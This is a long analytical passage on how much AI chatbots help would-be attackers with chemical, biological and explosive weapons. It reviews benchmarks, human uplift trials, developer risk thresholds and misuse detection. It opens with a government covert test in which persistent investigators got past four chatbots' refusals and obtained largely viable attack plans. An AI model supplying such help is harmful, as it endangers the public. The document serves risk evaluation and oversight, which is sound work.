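The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four services resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators persisted and obtained usable information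 from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the attack on the grid would have an effect. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one plan gave a date when its target event was not taking place, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. An attacker who trusted the chatbot without checking the plan might miss these errors.

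The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs, and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary searches. Both objections are fair, and GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but it said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Because GAO tested each chatbot only once, it also could not say which was safest. Its results are strong evidence that skilled and persistent people could get past all four services' safeguards, but much weaker evidence about how much the answers would help a novice.

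OpenAI later sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this. Replaying old requests is also easier for a model to pass than the original test, because investigators would have changed their next question after a new refusal.

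## Tests of chemical and explosives knowledge

A model that complies with an attacker's requests can provide only information, and a chemical attack requires much more than information. Most tests of chemical risk consist of written questions, and the meaning of their scores depends on which parts of an attack a well-informed adviser could help with.

### What a chemical attack requires

Gupta and colleagues divided a chemical attack into stages for their planning trial. After choosing an agent and a target, the attacker must obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent (first in small amounts, then in larger ones), prepare it for release and deliver it. He must also avoid poisoning himself. The table describes in general terms how far information can help at each stage.

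| Stage | What information can contribute | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | A general idea of what the process needs | Money, and suppliers willing to sell |
| Production | Published chemistry | Suitable equipment and practised laboratory skill |
| Handling and storage | Known hazards and safety rules | Protective equipment and careful habits |
| Delivery | General principles of how substances spread | Engineering, testing and access to the target |

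Production depends heavily on tacit knowledge. A chemist who has run a reaction many times notices that something looks wrong before an instrument confirms it, and knows which small departures from the written procedure matter. Making larger amounts brings new problems, because a large vessel loses heat more slowly for its size than a small flask. Delivery is hard to practise because a realistic rehearsal would be dangerous and might attract attention.

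The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more of the things listed in the right-hand column than almost any other terrorist group. By the early 1990s it had a lot of money, trained chemists, companies that could buy equipment for it, and a plant built to produce nerve agent in large quantities. The plant never worked as the cult intended, and leaks and accidents injured people inside it. In March 1995, when the leaders expected police raids, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it crudely on the Tokyo subway. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the cult had wanted to kill far more.

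Aum's chemists already knew the published chemistry, so a chatbot that only recited facts would have added little. The cult struggled with large-scale production, safe handling and delivery. An adviser that could diagnose a failing process might have helped with some of this, so tests of troubleshooting are more relevant than tests of recall. But part of the failure was unrelated to chemistry, because the cult rushed its last batch as the police were closing in.

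Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda had few trained scientists. Before the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, it had a safe haven, leaders who wanted chemical weapons, and trainers who tested crude poisons on animals, but it lost its bases without having produced a serious weapon. A chatbot could partly make up for missing specialists, so al-Qaeda would probably have gained more from one than Aum would. It would still have needed people who could do the laboratory work.

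These obstacles can be overcome. The Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria after it captured cities, industrial sites and laboratories. A lone attacker has none of those. The fictional attacker in Gupta and colleagues' chemical scenario had $7,500, a tiny fraction of what Aum spent.

### What the question sets measure

The most common test of chemical risk is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice benchmark. WMDP-Chem has 408 questions with four options each. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, domain experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. The topics include general chemistry, synthesis, procurement, purification, analysis and deployment, so the set includes questions about most stages of an attack.

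Anyone can download WMDP, so its developers left out whatever they considered too sensitive to publish. The questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need first, or closely related knowledge. A model could therefore answer all 408 correctly and still be unable to supply the most dangerous details. If it could supply them, its score would not reflect that.

ChemBench is a broader test of chemistry, with more than 2,700 questions. Its developers wrote some by hand and generated others from chemical databases. To study misuse, researchers use its 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and safety. The knowledge these cover is at least as necessary for keeping a factory safe as for poisoning someone.

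Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores on both sets for 18 models, some tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table combines some of these scores with newer WMDP-Chem scores from Amazon and from Reflection, the developer of Beam.

| Model | Date of report | WMDP-Chem | ChemBench, toxicity and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 43.3% | – |
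| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2025 | 53.2% | 33.0% |
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 71.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | July 2025 | 72.3% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2025 | 78.9% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | 79.4% | 40.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | 71% | – |
| Beam | November 2026 | 62.4% | – |
| Kimi K3 | November 2026 | 77% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | November 2026 | 78.2% | – |

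Every model in the table outscored the experts on WMDP-Chem, including a small Llama model from 2024. Shanghai AI Lab concludes from such results that hazardous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible across current models. That is probably true of the knowledge in the questions, but the comparison with experts is weak because the expert score comes from only two people, who worked without the reference material that chemists normally use.

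Guessing also affects the comparison. Suppose that someone knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

On this assumption, the experts knew about 24% of the answers and GLM-5.3 knew about 71%. The gap may mainly reflect breadth, since a chemist usually specialises in one part of the subject, while a model is trained on text about all of it. A production problem requires depth in one area, and it is unclear how well a broad quiz measures that depth.

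The models also rank differently on the two question sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest WMDP-Chem score in the table but did worse on ChemBench than the other three leading models from July 2025. No model reached 50% on the ChemBench questions. Without an expert score, it's hard to tell whether these results reflect limited knowledge of toxicity or very difficult questions.

The best WMDP-Chem scores hardly changed between July 2025 and November 2026, although models improved greatly at other work. Their knowledge of chemistry may have kept growing, since some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or depend on obscure facts that more reasoning can't supply. The testing methods also differed. Reflection's researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A to D, which gave it no chance to reason before answering and may have lowered its score.

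With 408 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between models, such as the one between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, mean little. The set can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it is no longer much use for tracking progress among the strongest.

High scores have not reliably meant practical help either. Shanghai AI Lab points out that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, yet earlier studies found that a range of models gave no significant uplift over internet access alone. Those studies tested older models and mostly concerned biological plans, but they are still a good reason not to treat a score of 78% as a measure of how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

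### Models against PhD-level experts

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides stronger evidence because its questions are private and open-ended. A model can't guess from a list of options, and its training data is less likely to contain the answers. The Institute has two sets of more than 280 questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, and include a subset on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The Institute compared models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience.

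| Measure | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' score on the full question set | 48% | 38% |
| First model to beat the experts | Third quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2024 |
| Best models' lead by late 2025 | Ahead of the experts, but by less than in biology | About 60% above the experts' score |
| Experts' score on troubleshooting | 38% | 44% |
| Best models' lead on troubleshooting | Ahead of the experts | Almost 90% above the experts' score |

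The report's summary applies the two large percentages to chemistry and biology together, but they come from the biology results. They are also relative to the experts' scores. A 60% lead over an expert score of 38% means that the best model scored about 61%, and a lead of almost 90% over 44% means a score a little over 80%. The chemists scored higher than the biology experts on the full set, which leaves less room for a large relative lead. A perfect model could beat the chemists by only about 108%, compared with about 163% for the biology experts. The experts' scores may therefore explain part of the difference between the fields.

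The AI Security Institute also asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for dual-use procedures in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. A model graded each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and researchers confirmed in a laboratory that selected ones could work. By December 2025 the Institute reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts on this task as well.

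These results are more worrying than the quiz scores because writing a protocol requires putting many facts in a workable order, and the ability to correct failures is close to what Aum lacked. The Institute found that every leading model it tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting. But the questions described each problem in words, so somebody had already noticed what was wrong and recorded the relevant details. A novice may not know which details to report.

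A model that can interpret photographs could reduce this difficulty, because a novice can send a picture of something he doesn't understand. In mid-2025 a model outscored experts for the first time on questions that combined text with laboratory images. The questions came from three biology tasks, two in bacteriology and one in virology. The results show that a model can help a user interpret what he sees in the lab, but not how well it would do so in chemistry. A photograph of a culture dish may contain more useful information than one of a clear liquid.

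The comparison dates from December 2025, and the leading models have improved since, so its chemistry results are best read as a lower limit on what current models can explain. The results measure the quality of advice on legitimate or dual-use work, not anyone's chance of making a weapon.

### How developers turn scores into decisions

Developers use such tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Their policies define capability thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help, which no quiz measures directly.

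OpenAI treats a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. This policy is reasonable when a good trial takes months, but it means that a "High" rating does not show that novices can make chemical weapons.

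Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause much greater harm. In June 2026 the company stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Evidently, a model can give a great deal of help and remain below that threshold. The judgement covers chemistry and biology together, so readers can't tell from it how much of the help was chemical.

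The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a Meta model built for programming, uses the similar names CB1 and CB2 for different risks. CB1 is the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. CB2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, and does not include chemical weapons. The report lists six knowledge tests for this domain, of which only WMDP includes chemistry.

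Reflection's assessment of Beam was similarly uneven. For biological weapons, the company used four tests of knowledge, two tasks in which the model used software tools, a test of refusals and a small trial with human participants. For chemical weapons, it published scores from only one test, WMDP-Chem, but also drew on an outside evaluation. It rated both risks "Limited", meaning no material change from comparable open-weight models.

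The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the model's score of 62.4% on WMDP-Chem as a sign of limited capability. That description is fair in comparison with GLM-5.3, but the score is still 19 points higher than the human experts'. One public quiz is therefore weak evidence for either alarm or reassurance.

Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* combines WMDP with studies of human users. Nova 2.0 Lite scored five points higher on the chemistry questions than Nova Premier, an earlier model, and two points lower on the biology questions. Amazon considered both scores typical of leading models. Amazon also had specialists collect questions in which the model must recognise a chemical from a drawing of its structure, judge the hazard and respond appropriately. This is one of the few published tests designed specifically for chemistry and, unlike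 WMDP, it includes images.

Some thresholds are based on how often a system answers restricted questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's criterion for releasing a system, which is that the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions from an internal test. The rule is easy to check, but like refusal rates generally, it ignores how dangerous the answered questions are.

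Shanghai AI Lab mixes capability and willingness in one number. Its chemical safety score is the average of a model's error rates on three tests of knowledge and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A score below 51.3% triggers an early warning, and most of the models it tested fell on the wrong side of the line. A model that knew every answer and refused every harmful request would score

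(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%

and would trigger the warning too. This is sensible for an open-weight model but seems too strict for a hosted one with reliable safeguards. The lab itself calls the threshold preliminary, and part of it rests on an assumed expert score of 80% on ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions, far above what any model achieved.

Most of the evidence reported under the combined label "chemical and biological" is thus about biology. Developers have good reason to put biology first. An infectious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed, while the harm from a chemical release is limited by how much the attacker made and where it went. But chemical weapons may be easier for a small group to attempt, and terrorists have already killed people with them. A developer that tests mainly for biological attacks may therefore learn little about whether its model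 would help with a smaller, more likely chemical attack.

Companies also prioritize biology in their safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards were often much easier to get around on subjects other than biological misuse. A company that has assessed biology carefully may therefore have weaker evidence about its model's chemistry knowledge, and weaker protection against misuse of that knowledge, than it does for biology.

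### How little is published about explosives

Explosives receive even less attention. WMDP-Chem includes questions about them, but developers report one score for the whole set. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing specific about bombs from reports on "chemical" capability, because a model that knows a lot about industrial chemistry and little about explosives could get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths.

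One exception is a manual test of Apertus, a family of open-weight models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national computing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the test scenario, in which a moderately sophisticated attacker wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapon at home. The team left out biological and nuclear weapons as impractical. It ran tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and tested both the models it planned to release and altered copies that no longer refused requests.

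The altered copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but the testers judged that none of those they examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home. The recipes also added nothing to what was already on the web. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

Testing copies without refusals was the right approach for a model that anyone can alter. However, Xu and colleagues report a judgement without scores, and they do not separate explosives from the other weapons. Altered copies often perform worse, so testing them may understate what the original knows. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, while Beam has about 500 billion, so a reassuring result for Apertus doesn't carry over to the strongest models.

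The GAO's covert tests, described earlier, also included an expert judgement on explosives, but it covered only the investigators' finished plans. Neither exercise shows how accurately a model answers many different questions about explosives, or where it makes mistakes.

Few tests have been published, probably partly because company policies focus on catastrophes, and most bombings kill far fewer people than the mass-casualty attacks those policies describe. Developers may also assume that models add little because information about explosives has long been public. That assumption is plausible for recipes but much less certain for correcting mistakes.

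Secrecy is another, better reason why so little has been published. A useful set of questions on explosives, published with correct answers, could work as a manual. The AI Security Institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Some governments and companies may therefore know much more than they have made public.

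Testers could publish the number of questions, the models' scores and a comparison with qualified specialists without releasing the questions. The AI Security Institute already does this for chemistry. For explosives, separate scores for recalling facts and correcting errors would be especially useful, because they would help show whether models mostly repeat old manuals or could also help a novice whose first attempt had failed.

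## Trials that compare people with and without a chatbot

Good advice on a failed experiment helps novices only if they can describe what went wrong, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Trials with human participants can test whether they can do this. Most published trials of this kind concern biology.

### The early planning trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results of one of the first trials, which RAND ran using models from the summer of 2023. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND recruited 15 teams of three people to plan attacks in four scenarios. All the teams had internet access. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, far longer than in most later planning trials.

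The main comparison used twelve of the teams, with only four in each condition. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher on a nine-point scale than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, according to scores quoted in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Gupta and colleagues give the trial's p-value as 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

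According to Walsh, RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Four teams per condition are too few to support such a broad claim. The published p-values imply that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one and a half to two points. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scores also depended heavily on who was in each team, and the judges considered none of the plans viable, even those from teams that had a chatbot and weeks to work. The lack of any viable plan is better evidence about the models of 2023 than the comparison of scores.

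OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It randomly gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The tasks ran from the first idea for an attack to the release of an agent, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

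With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, one that would put the average participant with GPT-4 above nearly 80% of the control group. Correcting for the many comparisons meant that an effect had to be even larger to be detected. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reports that OpenAI also called such information "relatively easy" to find online. If so, the control group already had access to much of what GPT-4 could offer.

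Two other trials also found no significant uplift. In Meta's Llama 3 exercise, pairs of people planned chemical or biological attacks. Anthropic's 2024 trial involved 30 experts and covered several kinds of CBRN weapon.

An Anthropic trial in 2025 found more uplift than the company had found before. Eight to ten people in each condition planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The rise fits the general improvement in models since 2023, but the groups were tiny, and the ratios compare scores for written plans. In a separate Anthropic trial that year, eight people did laboratory work, and the company found no evidence of uplift.

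### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues is most relevant to hands-on work. Seventy-seven participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

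The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four participants with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots greatly hindering or greatly helping participants.

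The organisers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would succeed, many more than actually did. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were closer but both still far too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with chatbots did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in a dish. In the chatbot group 68.8% managed it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was statistically significant. But this comparison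 leaves out people who gave up, and having a chatbot may affect who gives up.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%, but access could also slightly reduce the chance of success. The interval includes a doubling but excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

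The trial also tracked progress through a series of steps, and a larger share of the chatbot group succeeded at 21 of the 22 recorded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. The pattern does suggest that chatbots helped people get started, which could matter for a plotter who would otherwise give up in the first week.

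The chat records help explain why the lead did not result in more completed work. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but on a task that involved genetic sequences, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice has little chance of spotting such errors. The chatbot users requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

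Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Video can show physical technique, such as how to handle a flask, that text can't convey. Between weeks two and eight, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Forty percent of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But neither uploading images nor using the models more predicted success in cell culture, so it isn't clear that participants would have done better if they had made fuller use of the models.

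The results of the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, published in December 2025, were more favourable to the chatbot. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed a three-day laboratory procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with o1 and three with only the internet had succeeded after a second attempt, but their day-by-day account adds up to only two in the internet group.

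Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do without expert help. The observers' findings are more useful. In an earlier version of the pilot, a chatbot that could use video and speech repeatedly told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

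### Biology problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial done entirely on computers. The trial gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Some had only ordinary web resources, while others could also use several leading models and compare their answers. Accuracy was about 5% with web resources alone and just over 17% with the models.

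The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they rise faster than accuracy does. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4, which is still a substantial uplift, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

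Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the comparison favored the novices, because the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the sets. The result shows that a novice with time and a chatbot can outscore a hurried specialist without one, which is less alarming than if novices had matched the specialists' ability.

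The study also included only ten people without scientific backgrounds. They answered all the questions in six of the sets, alternating between working with models and without them. This keeps differences in ability from skewing the comparison, but ten people are a small sample for judging how other novices would do. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically completed one computing task. Some participants had worked on evaluating models before, and a few found questions from two of the sets online.

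Models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices must often have rejected a correct answer, asked a poor question or trusted the wrong model. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. On one set of very difficult questions, novices with models did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

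This fits the expectation that uplift will grow as people become more skilled with chatbots. A novice who copied the best model's answer would have done better on many of the questions, though copying works only when the task is to supply an answer.

The safeguards did not seem to hinder participants much. Nearly 90% of those with models did not indicate that refusals had caused them difficulty. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, and much of the material had ordinary scientific uses, so the figure is weak evidence of how models would respond to somebody who openly planned an attack.

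The longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours, was the only one of the eight sets in which the models made no clear difference. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on, so the setup was close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which a control group gets a folder of the relevant documents. The result suggests that much of a chatbot's help lies in finding the right source. The evidence is thin, because only 15 people took part, the instructions accidentally left out a required element, and some models refused to help.

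### Why the two results differ

The computer trial and the laboratory trial both used models from roughly the same months of 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so newer models cannot explain the gap between their results.

The main reason is probably that the trials measured different kinds of results. A model can write the complete answer to a question, so a participant only has to recognise it and enter it. But participants must keep a dish of cells free of contamination themselves, and they may fail through clumsiness or impatience even when following good instructions.

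The control groups also started from very different levels. People with only web resources answered about 5% of the computer problems correctly, which left a lot of room for improvement. In cell culture, 55.3% succeeded without a model, as many people had already learned what they needed from online videos. Even if everyone in the chatbot group had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8.

Part of the difference arises because the papers report different measures. The laboratory trial's cell-culture result is 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but about 1.8 as an odds ratio. Comparing 1.4 from one paper with 4.16 from the other therefore mixes two measures and exaggerates the gap.

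The computer trial could also detect an effect more easily, because it collected answers to hundreds of questions, while the laboratory trial's main result depended on nine people. The two findings are therefore compatible. Mid-2025 chatbots clearly helped novices find and apply specialised knowledge, and probably helped a little with practical work. The laboratory trial is too imprecise to show that the practical benefit was negligible.

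Neither trial covered all of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. In a real project, a chatbot might help people combine them, or the extra obstacles might make its help irrelevant.

### Planning trials in 2026

Gupta and colleagues ran the trial with the most participants, 527, to try out their threshold exceedance framework. The participants, who had limited training, wrote attack plans using either web search or an unreleased leading model. They had six hours on the first day, and one group returned for four more hours to revise its plans with the model.

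The table gives the results for each kind of weapon. The estimated chance of success is the chance of delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, of obtaining and smuggling the material. It is an average over the plans written or revised with the model, and the framework uses the lower of the technical and operational experts' estimates. The minimum comes from historical plots or thefts.

| Weapon | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of success | Minimum the framework requires | Material uplift |
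|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The chemical result is the most relevant to terrorism as practised so far. Experts rated most of the sampled instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's, yet the trial found no improvement in the technical quality of the plans. The chatbot's answers evidently gave participants little that they could not find or work out with a search engine, at least within a day.

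About 45 people planned a chemical attack with the model from the start, and 92 did so without it. Even before correcting for multiple comparisons, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a moderate or larger effect, at least about half the typical spread in scores, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The model appeared to improve the operational side of plans for chemical attacks when people revised them, and the improvement came close to the framework's threshold. The operational ratings include the chance that security forces would stop the plot, so this is one of the few trial results relevant to avoiding detection. But every participant who came back for the second day had the model, so no group revised its plans with web search alone. Four extra hours and a night's sleep would probably improve most plans, and the trial cannot separate that effect from the model's.

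The experts' estimates also look doubtful compared with historical cases. For new chemical plans, the technical experts put the average chances of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties both at 12%. This implies that almost every successful release would injure or kill at least 100 people. In the framework's database, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that led to a release, or about 5%, caused that many casualties. The scenario involved a crowded public event, which could justify a figure above 5%, but hardly one near 100%.

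After the trial, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had raised concern and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. An independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

A much smaller trial used newer models. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific education five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6.

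Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the averages depend on the scores of three people. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would be about 1.1. The trial can't show whether Kimi K3 was more helpful or that participant was unusually capable.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. No group worked without a model, so the trial did not measure uplift in the usual sense. The scores of zero do support part of the conclusion, because a person who scores zero with a chatbot cannot have gained any points from using it. But they support it only for the typical participant. Terrorism risk also depends on exceptional people, and a group of ten could easily include none.

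No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published, and Reflection reports that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The best evidence on practical work therefore comes from models more than a year old. Trials comparing people with and without the newest models have used only written exercises.

### Applying the results to simpler attacks

No comparable trials on explosives, or on planning a shooting or stabbing, are publicly known. The few trials that go beyond biology cover other CBRN weapons. Any estimate of how much a chatbot adds to an ordinary attack therefore has to rely on trials of tasks that are mostly much harder.

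The laboratory results have almost no bearing on attacks with a knife or a vehicle, which need no technical skill. A chatbot could affect such an attack through encouragement, help choosing a target or advice on staying unnoticed, and neither laboratory trial measured any of these.

Attacks with explosives are harder to carry out than knife attacks but easier than biological ones. The cell-culture task may be the closest available comparison, because it needed some manual skill but more than half of the novices mastered it from public sources. The model raised the success rate by 13 or 14 percentage points and saved several days. Because far more people attempt bombings than biological attacks, a similar gain for would-be bomb-makers could lead to more additional attacks than tripling a tiny chance of making a biological weapon.

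The comparison is loose, however, because the laboratory participants could keep trying after a mistake, whereas a bomb-maker's mistake may kill him or alert the police. Advice that prevents one error could therefore help him more than it would help them. Confident but wrong advice, such as the incorrect sequences and materials in the laboratory trial, could also harm him more.

Attack planning is closer to the computer trial, since much of it is finding and combining information. But Zhang and colleagues used questions that most people could not answer even with hours of searching, while the opening times and layout of a public building are easy to find. The results of their longest task suggest that a chatbot adds little to accuracy once somebody has the right source, so for a simple attack it may mainly save time and help the attacker notice mistakes.

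Researchers could study this middle ground without using weapons. They might ask novices to repair an unfamiliar machine, allow each person only a few attempts, and record how long each one takes and how many people they ask for help. The number of people asked would be especially useful because it would show whether a chatbot replaces the human contacts through which many plots are discovered.

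## How companies and police detect misuse, and where detection fails

A plotter who asks a hosted chatbot for help may avoid confiding in a friend who would have told others, but he leaves a written record with the company that runs the service. That record can help prevent an attack only if someone finds his conversation among an enormous number of others, judges it correctly and tells the police in time.

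### From an automated flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the process works on ChatGPT. Suppose a man spends a week asking about crowds at a stadium and then asks how to get a weapon past the gates.

1. Software scans what he types and how he uses the service. It includes classifiers (programs trained to recognise certain kinds of text), reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and tools that recognise known harmful files.
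2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. She can dismiss the flag, escalate it or decide that he has broken the rules.
3. If he has committed a serious breach, the company closes his account. It may also close his other accounts, and it tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.
4. In a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
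5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

Most cases end at the third step, which involves only the company and the user. A ban stops the service from helping him, but he also learns that he has been noticed. The company can then no longer monitor him unless he comes back and it recognises him.

OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account, and it plans to tell parents if the user is a teenager. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that the existing alerts in ChatGPT's teen version often reached parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating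 disorders.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself.

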